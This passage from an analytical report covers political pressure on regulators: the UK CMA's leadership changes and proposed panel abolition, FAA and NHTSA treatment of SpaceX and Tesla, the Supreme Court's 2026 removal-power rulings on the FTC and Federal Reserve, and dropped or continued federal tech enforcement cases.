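| 2020–21 | 38 | 50% | 39% |
| 2021–22 | 55 | 38% | 29% |
| 2022–23 | 43 | 72% | 63% |
| 2023–24 | 54 | 59% | 54% |
| 2024–25 | 41 | 49% | 29% |
| April to October 2025 | 20 | 20% | 25% |

Slaughter and May argue that government pressure has already affected the CMA's decisions. Companies do not have to notify the CMA of mergers in Britain, so it can largely choose which ones it reviews, and a milder mix of cases may itself result from a more lenient policy.

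The figures support this argument only in part. The share of cases with a competition problem fell most sharply in 2024–25, and Bokkerink was chair for all but the last ten weeks of that year. The share was also 29 percent in 2021–22, so the two years around the Microsoft case may have been the exception. The drop in case review meetings is more striking. At the previous year's rate, about ten of the 20 cases decided between April and October 2025 would have reached one, but only four did. The sample is small, but it points to a real shift after the change of chair, towards the kind of restraint that leaves no decision for anyone to criticise.

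Gurr became permanent chair on 27 February 2026 for a five-year term, after a hearing before the House of Commons business and trade committee. According to Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope* (2026), the committee backed him but worried about his Amazon background, the way his predecessor had left and weak enforcement. It complained that the CMA had vetoed no mergers over the past year. That was not quite right, because the CMA had blocked one in January 2026 and confirmed an older block in September 2025. Gurr replied that most mergers cause no concern. He later withdrew from any decision on whether to investigate Amazon under Britain's digital markets law.

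The CMA's digital markets unit had 62 of its planned 200 staff by then. The committee wanted ministers to demand rigorous use of the new digital powers. This was also political pressure, but for more enforcement. It was oversight because the committee did not ask for a particular outcome for any firm. The committee also asked ministers to reaffirm the CMA's independence in individual cases.

### The proposal to abolish the panel

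On 20 January 2026, a year after Bokkerink's departure, the government proposed to abolish the panel and have committees of the CMA's board take Phase 2 decisions instead. Each committee would combine senior CMA staff, non-executive board members and outside experts appointed by the business secretary. Weil's *UK Government sets out CMA reform agenda* adds that non-executives and outside experts would make up at least half of every committee. The chief executive would sit on the committees for the most important cases.

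The government's main argument is that the CMA's leaders have to answer to Parliament for its biggest merger decisions but don't take them. In 2023 Cardell publicly defended the Microsoft decision, although Coleman's group had made it. The government also expects faster and more consistent decisions, and says the panel is hard to explain to international businesses. Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* reports that the panel had already drawn criticism for making the CMA's policy unpredictable.

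These are reasonable points, and the Microsoft case partly supports the complaint about process. Companies should not learn too late what would satisfy the decision-makers. But the CMA began fixing that in 2023 without abolishing anything. Slaughter and May also doubt that busy board members would work faster than a group formed to decide a single case.

Consumer and industry groups, which are unusual allies, both object to abolishing the panel. Which?, the consumer organisation, calls the reasons for abolishing it flawed in McDonald's *Which? response to the Department for Business and Trade's consultation*. CCIA, an association of technology companies, warns of lost business expertise and more confirmation bias in *Refining the UK's competition regime* (2026). CCIA's objection is notable because companies in this industry have the most to gain from a friendlier CMA.

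The law firm Paul, Weiss raises the strongest legal objection to the government's plan. Courts can overturn a British merger decision only if it is irrational or the CMA made a legal or procedural error, not because they think it was wrong. Governments defended this limit in 2002 and 2013 on the grounds that an independent panel had already given the case a second look. The present government wants to remove the panel but keep the limit. Lawyers for merging companies naturally want fuller appeals, but the government's position is still inconsistent.

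The other worry is political influence. Ministers already choose the panel's members, so appointments would change less than it might seem. But in 2023, a minister who disliked a block could replace the CMA's chair and still face the same inquiry group. Under the new model, a committee of the CMA's board would make the decision, and ministers have already replaced that board's chair once, so companies would have more reason to lobby ministers. The government promises safeguards for independence but has not described them in detail.

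The CMA supports "the vast majority" of the package, according to its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, but opposed a requirement for ministers to approve changes to its main guidance. Its support is weak evidence that the plan is harmless, since its leaders had recently seen ministers replace a chair they considered off-message.

No one has reversed the Microsoft decision, which produced Ubisoft's streaming rights and Microsoft's undertakings. But the government now wants to abolish the panel that was able to refuse Microsoft's arguments in August 2023. Revenge for Activision is too simple an explanation. A different party was in power by the time Bokkerink was removed, 21 months after the block, and he had no vote in the Microsoft case. His removal therefore belongs in the record as a separate event, marked "leader removed" and not tied to any single decision. Still, a regulator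 can win a case and later lose the arrangements that let it win, and the loss may come too late for anyone to connect the two.

### Since the proposal

The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026. It would replace the panel, shorten the CMA's studies of whole markets and clarify which mergers the CMA can review, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*. Paul, Weiss had expected most of the changes to take effect no earlier than the end of 2026. The panel keeps its role until the new law is in force.

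Starmer lost office in July. His successor, Andy Burnham, brought Reynolds back as business secretary and added science to his job (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*). The minister who had accepted Bokkerink's resignation was therefore responsible for the CMA again. Reynolds said he had no plans to change the steer, and that it and the earlier changes of personnel "get the balance right" (Menon, 2026, *UK antitrust watchdog will keep focus on growth, minister says*).

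That September a report from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, called for a new steer stating that bold enforcement against large technology companies is itself good for growth. The report's author had interviewed Bokkerink. Will Hayter, who runs the CMA's digital markets work, said at the launch that a new steer was "a question for the government".

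## 2024 to 2026: American safety agencies and Elon Musk's companies

An American president can influence an agency inside one of his departments without a new law, whereas the British government had to propose one before it could change who decides merger cases. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and licenses rocket launches, belongs to the Department of Transportation. So does NHTSA, the car safety agency that imposed the seat-belt interlock in 1973.

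In 2024 the FAA had an open case against the rocket maker SpaceX, and NHTSA was investigating the carmaker Tesla, both run by Elon Musk. Musk gave an estimated $250 million to Trump's election campaign that year, according to Newsday (2025). When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he put Musk in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House team that cut jobs and spending across the government.

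### Two launches in 2023

On 17 September 2024 the FAA (2024) proposed to fine SpaceX $633,009 for departing, during two launches in 2023, from the procedures in its licence application, which licence holders must follow. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA, SpaceX Spar Over Fines, Starship IFT-5 Delay* (2024), the FAA alleged that in June SpaceX ran a satellite launch from an unapproved control room and skipped a readiness check due two hours before lift-off. The FAA proposed $175,000 for each of these violations. It also alleged that in July SpaceX used a new propellant farm without approval, for which it proposed $283,009, the legal maximum for a single violation.

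SpaceX had applied for permission to make all these changes. Payload's *SpaceX vs. FAA* summarises the company's defence that the FAA had known about them in advance and had not made it stop. SpaceX also said that federal range safety officials had approved the propellant farm, and that FAA staff were on duty during the countdown and let it continue. This is a fair complaint about a slow regulator and a decent argument for a smaller fine, but a licence would mean little if its holder could change the terms just by announcing the change.

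Musk called the fines "More lawfare" and said that SpaceX would sue (Einhorn, 2024, *Musk slams FAA fine on SpaceX, threatens to sue for 'regulatory overreach'*).

### The Starship licence

SpaceX was also waiting for permission to fly Starship, the rocket that NASA had hired it to turn into a Moon lander, on its fifth test. This time the company wanted to catch the returning booster with mechanical arms at its Texas launch site. In mid-August it told the FAA that the flight would affect a larger area than earlier reviews had covered, so the FAA had to consult other agencies. SpaceX had hoped to fly in September. The FAA told it to expect no licence before late November, according to FLYING's *SpaceX Starship Launch Delay ‘Necessary,’ FAA Administrator Tells Congress*.

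The politicians' impatience was partly reasonable. Starship was due to land American astronauts on the Moon, and Representative Brian Babin, who chaired a House space subcommittee, feared that China would get there first while red tape held up American companies.

On 24 September, FAA administrator Michael Whitaker appeared at a House hearing about Boeing. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, asked him about the "undue scrutiny" of SpaceX and whether the Starship delay was in the public interest. Whitaker answered that safety was in the public interest and that fines were "the only tool we have" to make companies comply. When asked how SpaceX could fly sooner, he suggested that the company follow the regulations.

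Whitaker also got things wrong. He said that SpaceX had "launched without a permit", but according to SpaceNews the company had licences for both launches, and the FAA accused it of breaking their terms. He said that SpaceX had moved the propellant farm closer to the public, while SpaceX said it had moved it further away. He described the study of Starship's sonic booms as a safety matter. SpaceX called it environmental paperwork, and the FAA's explanation supports the company, since it attributed the delay to the flight's environmental impact. SpaceX overreached in turn when it wrote to Kiley that every statement Whitaker had made was incorrect. Whitaker had said that the company was in breach of environmental law, and it was facing a federal fine of $148,378, partly over wastewater from its launch pad.

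Musk posted that Whitaker "needs to resign" (Tingley, 2024, *SpaceX's Elon Musk calls on FAA chief to resign*). The next day Kiley wrote to Whitaker, accusing him of "apparent falsehoods" (Representative Kiley's office, 2024, *Representative Kiley Demands Answers from FAA Administrator Whitaker*). A legislator may properly correct an official's testimony, and Kiley's broader question about whether the FAA needed reform was ordinary oversight. His complaint about the fine was closer to interference, because SpaceX still had more than three weeks to answer the charges. Musk held no public office then, so his posts were lobbying.

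The FAA issued the licence on 12 October 2024, about six weeks earlier than it had told SpaceX to expect, and said the company had met all safety, environmental and other requirements. Starship flew the next day and the tower caught the booster. The FAA never dropped its requirement to consult other agencies. The wait depended on those consultations, which can finish early. The licence therefore counts as settled on conditions, though the early date makes it reasonable to suspect that the complaints sped up the decision.

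### An administrator leaves early

In September 2024 Musk could not make Whitaker resign, because Whitaker's term ran into 2028 and Joe Biden, who had appointed him, was still president. Whitaker's position was much weaker after Trump won the election. In December he announced that he would leave on inauguration day, 20 January 2025, and he did.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Musk, "You got what you wanted" (Senator Warren's office, *Warren Presses Musk for Answers on His Role in Resignation*, 2025). She wrote days after a collision over Washington killed 67 people, at a time when the FAA had no Senate-confirmed administrator. She offered no evidence that Musk or Trump had asked Whitaker to resign as FAA administrator, and his resignation did not cause the crash.

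Still, the FAA's leadership does not have to change with the presidency. In his first term Trump let Michael Huerta, an Obama appointee, serve out his five years. Whitaker left almost four years early, after Elon Musk, the president-elect's biggest supporter, had publicly demanded his resignation. He was most likely forced out, so the FAA's mark is "leader removed", though with less certainty than for Michael O'Rielly at the FCC. Whitaker's fixed term offered him little protection once he expected the White House to want him out.

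### What became of the fines

Sean Duffy, Trump's choice for transportation secretary, had his confirmation hearing five days before Whitaker left. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Senate committee's chair, asked him to commit to "reviewing these penalties", according to Skift's *Trump's Pick for Transportation Chief* (2025). Duffy promised to review the FAA's handling of launches. Cruz was asking the FAA's future boss to reconsider a pending case against a named company, which is interference even though he asked in public.

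*Calculating Risk* (2025), a memo by Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reported that the FAA had published nothing further on the SpaceX fines by late April 2025. Neither the FAA nor SpaceX appears to have announced an outcome since. This silence doesn't show that the agency dropped the case, because Boeing paid a fine for safety violations without any announcement, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*. SpaceX may have paid in full, negotiated a lower figure or paid nothing, so whether the FAA backed down can't be judged until someone produces the case file.

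SpaceX's Starship exploded on 16 January 2025, and debris fell across busy Caribbean air routes. ProPublica found that a plane with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel while waiting and had to cross the closed zone to land. The FAA cleared the next flight in February with the investigation still open, and that rocket exploded too. The agency could have suspended the licence but did not, and in May it raised the annual limit on Starship launches in Texas from five to 25.

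The FAA also became more careful in some ways. Before the flight in May, it closed a stretch of airspace 1,600 nautical miles long and made SpaceX launch outside peak hours. Kelvin Coleman, who ran the FAA's commercial space office, told ProPublica that the risks had stayed within the agency's limits. The rule that allowed a new flight before an investigation had finished dated from Trump's first term. Congress has told the FAA both to promote commercial spaceflight and to keep the public safe, so the agency might have made the same choices for any company. The Transportation Department was lenient with others as well. In December 2025 it waived part of a $140 million penalty that Southwest Airlines had agreed to under Biden, according to Durbin (2025).

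### Job cuts at NHTSA

At the same hearing, Duffy took a different position on Tesla. "I will let NHTSA do its investigation," he said, and he promised not to interfere even under political pressure. NHTSA was then examining Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which despite its name requires a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. The agency had opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

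DOGE began cutting staff at NHTSA within a month of the inauguration. *Musk's DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency* (Condon, 2025) describes a mixture of firings, buyouts and layoffs. NHTSA called the cuts "modest" and said it was still considerably larger than four years earlier. According to press reports that spring, the agency lost about 30 of roughly 800 jobs, disproportionately among the specialists who assess self-driving cars. Musk, who had accused the agency of holding back the technology with its investigations and recalls, had an obvious conflict of interest.

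The pattern of the cuts does not prove that Musk meant to protect Tesla. DOGE mostly dismissed recent hires across the government because they were the easiest to fire. NHTSA's automation office was only about two years old, so a rule applied uniformly to new staff would have hit it hardest. But an official with no stake in Tesla would have had good reason to exempt the office.

Job cuts are an unusual means of pressure. Congress votes on agencies' budgets in public, but DOGE shrank agencies without a vote. Officials can cut jobs without naming a company or cancelling a decision, which leaves courts no ruling to review and agency heads no order to refuse. Cases later take longer, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a case is slow because of the cuts or because it is difficult. NHTSA took 17 months to move its poor-visibility inquiry to the next stage, and nobody outside the agency can tell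 how much of that time, if any, was due to the missing staff.

### The cases NHTSA opened

NHTSA kept investigating Tesla, although an analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) expected Trump's closeness to Musk to lead to the "defanging" of the regulators that had been stifling the company. In August 2025 the agency began an audit of Tesla's crash reports, some of which had arrived months late, and it later opened or widened several other inquiries. The table draws on Newsday (2026), a Xinhua story reposted as Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), and two NHTSA files, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) and *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

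| Opened | Subject | Vehicles | Reports | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Failure to warn drivers in fog, glare and dust | 3.2 million (2.4 million at first) | 9 crashes (4 at first) | Engineering analysis, March 2026 |
| October 2025 | Running red lights and driving on the wrong side | 2.88 million | 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries | Preliminary evaluation |
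| September 2026 | Whether the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, meets federal standards | About 1,000 | None cited | Audit |
| October 2026 | Robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | 4 reports, no crashes | Deciding whether to investigate |

An engineering analysis is the more serious stage, after which NHTSA may seek a recall. Tesla told the agency that its latest software would have prevented three of the nine poor-visibility crashes. NHTSA opened the Cybercab inquiry on the day the cars began carrying paying passengers in Austin.

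Tesla also recalled nearly 3 million cars in August 2026 because their doors might be hard to open after a crash (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*). NHTSA had been investigating reports of door handles that trapped passengers. It is unclear how hard the agency had to push for the recall.

NHTSA has also ruled in Tesla's favour. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency turned down a request to recall an estimated 2.2 million cars because it found no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed. An impartial regulator would probably rule for Tesla in some cases and against it in others.

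On 16 June 2026 the Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, about Tesla's claims that its software is up to ten times safer than a human driver. The letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), lists flaws in the comparison. Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag went off with a federal count of crashes in which a car needed towing, which includes many milder ones. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older. Finally, it counted a crash only if the software had been on within the last five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the software created a dangerous situation and the driver took over six seconds before the crash, Tesla would not count that crash against the software.

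The senators asked NHTSA to make companies report the miles they drive, because nobody can work out a crash rate without mileage. They also asked why the agency let Tesla black out the details of its crashes, and wanted answers by 6 July. By the standard applied to Kiley and Cruz, most of this was oversight, since it concerned a general reporting rule. The senators' questions about Tesla touched on open investigations, but they did not demand a result, unlike Cruz, who asked for particular penalties to be revisited. The complaint about secrecy still applied in November, when Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described how redacted federal records limit what the public can learn.

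### Why NHTSA kept going

The law may be part of the reason. Congress gave NHTSA its powers over defects, and a president can't cancel a statute. The agency also has to answer petitions from the public, which is how the school-zone case began. Trump did cancel the executive order under which the Labor Department was investigating alleged discrimination at Tesla, and that inquiry stopped within weeks of his inauguration, according to the Democratic staff memo. But according to the same memo, the Justice Department also dropped a case accusing SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees, even though that case rested on a statute. The law makes it harder to stop an inquiry but doesn't force an agency to open one, and NHTSA could have left the poor-visibility case at its first stage for years.

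Crash reports probably mattered more. NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes involving automated driving. Watchdogs had feared that the new administration would abolish the rule, but the agency kept it in a relaxed form in 2025. Carmakers must file the reports whether or not anyone wants an investigation, and owners complain, journalists keep count and senators write letters. If the agency did nothing with 58 reports on file, it would have to explain itself after the next death. Crash reports do not explain the Cybercab inquiry, which began before any crash.

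Career staff may have carried on as before, but they can't have done so for long against their leaders' wishes. Morrison, a Trump appointee, publicly defended the Cybercab inquiry, saying that NHTSA supports automated vehicles but has "to ensure that all of our laws are followed" (Pulse 2.0, *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Tesla Cybercab Self-Certification Following Austin Deployment*). His agency is also rewriting eight safety standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, to allow for cars like the Cybercab. A government that wants driverless cars to spread has its own reasons to check them, since a bad crash could turn the public against all of them.

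Judging by the dates, Musk's quarrel with Trump could explain only some of NHTSA's actions against Tesla. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, and within days Trump was threatening to cancel his companies' contracts. NHTSA's audit of Tesla's crash reports followed in August. But the two men were talking again by late September, and the agency opened the red-light inquiry in October and escalated the poor-visibility case in March 2026. The quarrel also did not turn Trump against SpaceX's interests. In August 2025 he signed an order to speed up commercial launches, which the FAA later cited when it approved new Starship flight paths.

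All four explanations predict that NHTSA would open cases, so the list of cases can't show which one is right. The treatment of other companies is slightly more informative. Ford's driver-assistance system was under investigation after two fatal crashes, and Waymo's driverless taxis were also under scrutiny, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* (2026). The agency seems to have treated Tesla as one of several companies with a risky new product, which counts against the idea that the inquiries were meant to punish Musk. Internal records showing who proposed each case, and whether anyone delayed it, would be much stronger evidence.

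This report rates NHTSA's decisions as "held" and the agency itself as "budget or powers cut", because it lost jobs. The "held" rating is provisional. An investigation demands less of both NHTSA and Tesla than a recall does, and it is not yet clear what the agency will do if Tesla refuses to fix a fault in the self-driving software that Musk has made central to the company's future.

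## 2025 to 2026: The US president gains the power to dismiss regulators

Unlike NHTSA and the FAA, the FTC is outside the cabinet departments. From 1914 the law let presidents dismiss its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a type of rule lawyers call removal protection. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's protection in 1935 and struck it down in June 2026.

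### The commission model

Congress gave the FTC five commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Each serves seven years, and the terms end at different times so that a new president inherits commissioners his predecessor chose. No more than three may belong to one party. Congress had used a similar design for its railway regulator in 1887, and later copied it for agencies that oversee nuclear power, labour disputes and dangerous products.

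The rest of the design depends on removal protection. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can get around the party limit by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court decision that overturned the 1935 ruling, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch both recounted the ruling's origins. William Humphrey, a Republican former congressman with ties to the timber industry, joined the FTC in 1925. While a commissioner, he described the agency to the press as a "bureaucracy gone insane". President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to his New Deal and asked Humphrey to resign. Humphrey refused, so Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary, which is why the case is called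 *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

The executor won unanimously, even though the justices had ruled in 1926, in a case about a postmaster in Oregon, that presidents may dismiss executive officers as they please. To get around that precedent, they reasoned in 1935 that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power". They called its work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning that it helped Congress by investigating and the courts by judging complaints. This was always a strained description of an agency that brought charges against companies.

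### The firing of Rebecca Slaughter

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he chose a new FTC chairman, as the law allowed, and the previous one resigned, as is customary. That left two Republicans and two Democrats. In March he fired the Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Without accusing them of neglecting their duties, he wrote that their continued service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities and that the Constitution gave him the authority to remove them.

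Both sued. Bedoya later left the case to look for other work, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. A federal judge ruled for Slaughter in July 2025 and ordered the government to let her do her job. In September an appeals court refused to suspend that order, because the 1935 ruling concerned the same agency and the same statutory wording. The Supreme Court then suspended the order and agreed to hear the case before the appeals court had finished with it. The BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's warning that the president could now extinguish the agencies' "bipartisanship and independence".

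Slaughter was therefore out of office for most of the fifteen months before she lost her case. Protection from dismissal works only if courts enforce it during the case, and by the autumn of 2025 the Supreme Court had stopped doing so. Trump had also fired Democratic members of other bodies, including those dealing with workplace discrimination and unsafe products (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

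### The majority's argument

The Court ruled against Slaughter on 29 June 2026 by six votes to three. Roberts's opinion rests on five steps:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president and makes him responsible for carrying out the laws. The framers preferred one person to a council because members of a council can hide behind each other.
2. Officials who carry out the laws use the president's power, not their own. If he cannot dismiss them, they can use his power against his wishes, and voters cannot tell whom to blame.
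3. The first Congress accepted this in 1789. When it set up the first departments, it treated the power to dismiss their heads as something the president already had.
4. The 1935 exception covered only agencies with no executive power. Later rulings established that writing binding rules and suing companies are executive acts, and in 1988 the Court conceded that the FTC had probably exercised executive power even in 1935.
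5. The FTC now enforces some 80 statutes. It writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies for penalties, so the president must be able to dismiss its members at will.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, mainly attacked the second and third steps. She thought it was circular to infer a power of dismissal from the words "executive Power", because the dispute was about whether Congress can restrict that power. She added that the Constitution mentions removal from office only in connection with impeachment, that Congress creates the offices, and that even the British Parliament could restrict the Crown's power to dismiss officials. Sotomayor also argued that the debate of 1789 was about whether the Senate had to consent to a dismissal, and that it left open whether Congress could limit the reasons for one. She cited scholars broadly sympathetic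 to the majority who agreed with this reading.

Sotomayor makes the stronger argument about 1789, but Roberts is right that the 1935 decision was badly reasoned. Sotomayor argued that removal protection is lawful even for an agency with some executive power, and she did not claim that the FTC has none. She added that Congresses and more than a dozen presidents had relied on this for about ninety years. A bad argument in 1935 doesn't make the result wrong, so the case depends on whether Congress may limit the president's power to dismiss. The Constitution's text does not settle that question and the early history supports both sides, which seems to me a good reason to have left a working arrangement alone.

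The two sides also disagreed about whether independence keeps politics out of agencies. Roberts argued that removal protection insulates agencies from the president but not from politics, and often makes them more obedient to Congress. The FTC's history supports him, from the Pillsbury hearing of 1955 to the 1980 law that cut its powers. Sotomayor replied that presidents already had plenty of influence, since they chose the chair, shaped the budget and could dismiss a commissioner for neglect. The FTC's priorities had shifted with each recent president.

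If both are right, removal protection never stopped elected officials from setting a regulator's general direction, but it did make it harder for a president to dictate the result of a particular case. The power to dismiss regulators at will gives a president both kinds of control, because he need not give a reason. Supporters of the ruling see this control as its purpose. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commentary for the conservative Daily Signal, stresses that the power belongs to "any president", so a Democrat will inherit it too.

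Gorsuch voted with the majority but wrote separately about the consequences. Congress had given independent agencies power to make rules and judge disputes as well as to enforce the law, perhaps because it believed that presidents could not control them. Now that presidents can, he wrote, a company out of favour with the White House might face an investigation by one agency, a new rule from a second and a trial before the in-house judges of a third. Congress could take the powers back, but a president could veto the attempt, so Gorsuch wanted the courts to limit what Congress may delegate.

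The ruling applies to the heads of agencies, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the justices did not directly address junior officials or career staff. Career staff do most of the work on any case, and the government's lawyer did not deny at the hearing that his reasoning might extend to them. Separately, the administration has made it easier to dismiss people in tens of thousands of other posts. If Congress now creates a commission to enforce a law, such as the AI regulator that several bills propose, the president will probably be able to fire its members.

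### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court stopped Trump from firing a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". On 20 August 2025 the head of a housing agency posted a letter accusing one of them, Lisa Cook, of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour. Five days later he fired her, the first time a president had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111 years.

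In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts rejected the government's claims that courts could not review the president's reasons, that almost any concern about a governor's integrity was enough for dismissal, and that judges could not keep Cook in office during the lawsuit. But the decision rests on the narrower point that the law entitled Cook to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. A social media post that read "Cook must resign, now!!!" gave her none of these. The justices did not decide whether the accusation was true or, if it was, whether it would be sufficient cause to dismiss her.

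Roberts did say that courts deciding that question should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. He said they should also ask whether it shows that she is unfit or merely gives the president an excuse to find a "more congenial" replacement.

He gave two main reasons for treating the central bank differently from the FTC. First, the president had little control over the two earliest national banks, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, and framers of the Constitution helped set them up. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a "suspicion" of political manipulation would destroy confidence in such a bank. Second, the Federal Reserve sets its own budget, and representatives of its regional banks, which private banks own, help decide interest rates.

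Sotomayor agreed that Cook should stay but asked why the founders' worry about political interference should apply only to money. The Federal Reserve can also seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, and a fine from a central bank is as much an executive act as a fine from the FTC. Roberts had written that the central bank need not stay "trapped in amber", so the tradition behind it may grow to fit a modern economy. He did not treat the tradition behind other commissions, which dates from 1887, the same way.

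Roberts's best argument for protecting Cook applies to other regulators too. He wrote that if any misstep could become a pretext for removal, a governor would know it, and it would "surely weigh on him" when he voted. FTC commissioners have the same reason to hold back. A politicised central bank may have a larger financial cost, but Roberts relied mostly on the bank's history and role, and an important regulator without that history cannot make the same argument.

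Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities, and the vote in Cook's case was five to four. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that presidents can still fire governors if they establish a cause more carefully than Trump did. Governors have some protection, but it is weak because it now depends on how judges assess the next accusation.

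### The technology cases that went away

Federal agencies had dropped many cases against technology companies long before these rulings. The fullest count comes from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the administration's policies. It tracked the investigations and lawsuits that Trump inherited from Joe Biden. After six months, 47 of the 142 cases, about a third, had been withdrawn or halted, according to The American Prospect.

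Public Citizen's *Deleting Tech Enforcement* (2025) breaks part of the total down by industry. The row for other technology companies is the remainder, assuming no case falls into two groups. The figure of nine halted cases comes from 404 Media's *Trump Has Dropped a Third of All Government Investigations Into Big Tech*.

| Type of company | Withdrawn | Halted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 20 | 3 | 23 |
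| Financial technology | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Other technology | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| All | 38 | 9 | 47 |

Nearly three-quarters of the cases concerned crypto or financial firms, most of them far smaller than Google or Meta, so the headline about "Big Tech" is rather misleading. The remaining companies included Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX and Tesla.

The administration's reason was that the previous government had "weaponized" enforcement, and Trump froze whole categories of cases by executive order. For crypto, the more specific argument was that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had been suing companies without first writing rules for them. When the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, in February 2025, it said that it wanted to rethink its whole approach to the industry and was not judging the merits of the case. This is a respectable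 position, and presidents are elected partly to change such priorities, but it is less persuasive because Trump's family went into the crypto business in 2024.

Public Citizen sees a different motive. Technology companies had spent $1.2 billion on political influence since 2024, most of it on Republicans, according to 404 Media. A report from Senator Murphy's office, with a foreword by Public Citizen's research director, Rick Claypool, covered 122 companies of all kinds whose cases were no longer being pursued. A fifth had donated to Trump's inauguration, and a third had business or political ties to him. Without the same figures for companies whose cases continued, nobody can tell whether companies with these links to Trump did better than others.

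The count also covers only publicly known cases, treats a pause the same as a final dismissal, and does not compare Trump's first months with those of earlier presidents, who also dropped some of their predecessors' cases. Nor can it distinguish political favours from weak cases. Microsoft and Activision, for example, are both listed as beneficiaries, and the FTC did abandon its challenge to their merger in May 2025, but by then an appeals court had ruled against the FTC and the companies had been one business for 19 months. According to Gizmodo, Claypool, who wrote the technology report, told 404 Media that he had never seen a retreat from enforcement on this scale. He may well be right that the scale is unusual, but the count alone can't establish it.

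Most of the retreat from enforcement did not need the Slaughter ruling. Public Citizen's *Enforcement Actions Against Over 100 Corporations Stopped by Trump*, an earlier count covering every industry, found 109 cases frozen or dropped in the first two months. Of these, 45 belonged to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, and 30 to the Justice Department. The president could already dismiss the heads of both at will, the bureau's because of a 2020 Supreme Court ruling. Even the SEC has no removal protection in its statute, as Gorsuch mentioned in a footnote. Presidents had behaved as though it did, so the SEC's long independence had rested on a custom that any president could end.

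### The cases that went ahead

A regulator can still act against large companies when the president can fire its members. The FTC took its monopoly case against Meta to trial in April 2025, a month after Trump fired the commission's Democrats, and lost that November. In August 2025 Public Citizen named Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies "poised to exploit" their ties with the administration. Six weeks later the FTC, which by then had only Republican members, won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon under a law on online subscriptions. It had filed the case under Biden over the way Amazon signed people up for Prime. The Justice Department also kept pressing a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

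In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began that summer, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

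The FTC did not need a new AI law for the inquiry because it relied on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which Congress had narrowed after the fight over children's advertising. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

These cases show that enforcement can continue under presidential control, but not that the FTC decides freely, because an agency that follows the president's wishes will also look vigorous when he wants a company investigated. A case that the FTC pursued despite open White House opposition would be better evidence of its independence. The Amazon and Meta cases come closer to this than the AI inquiries do, since both companies had courted Trump, but he never publicly told the FTC to drop either case.

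### A governor's letter in California

The Slaughter ruling concerns the federal president, so each state still decides how far its own regulators answer to a governor. California voters created the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, by approving Proposition 24 in 2020. The governor appoints two of its five board members, including the chair, and the attorney general and the leaders of the legislature's two houses choose the other three.

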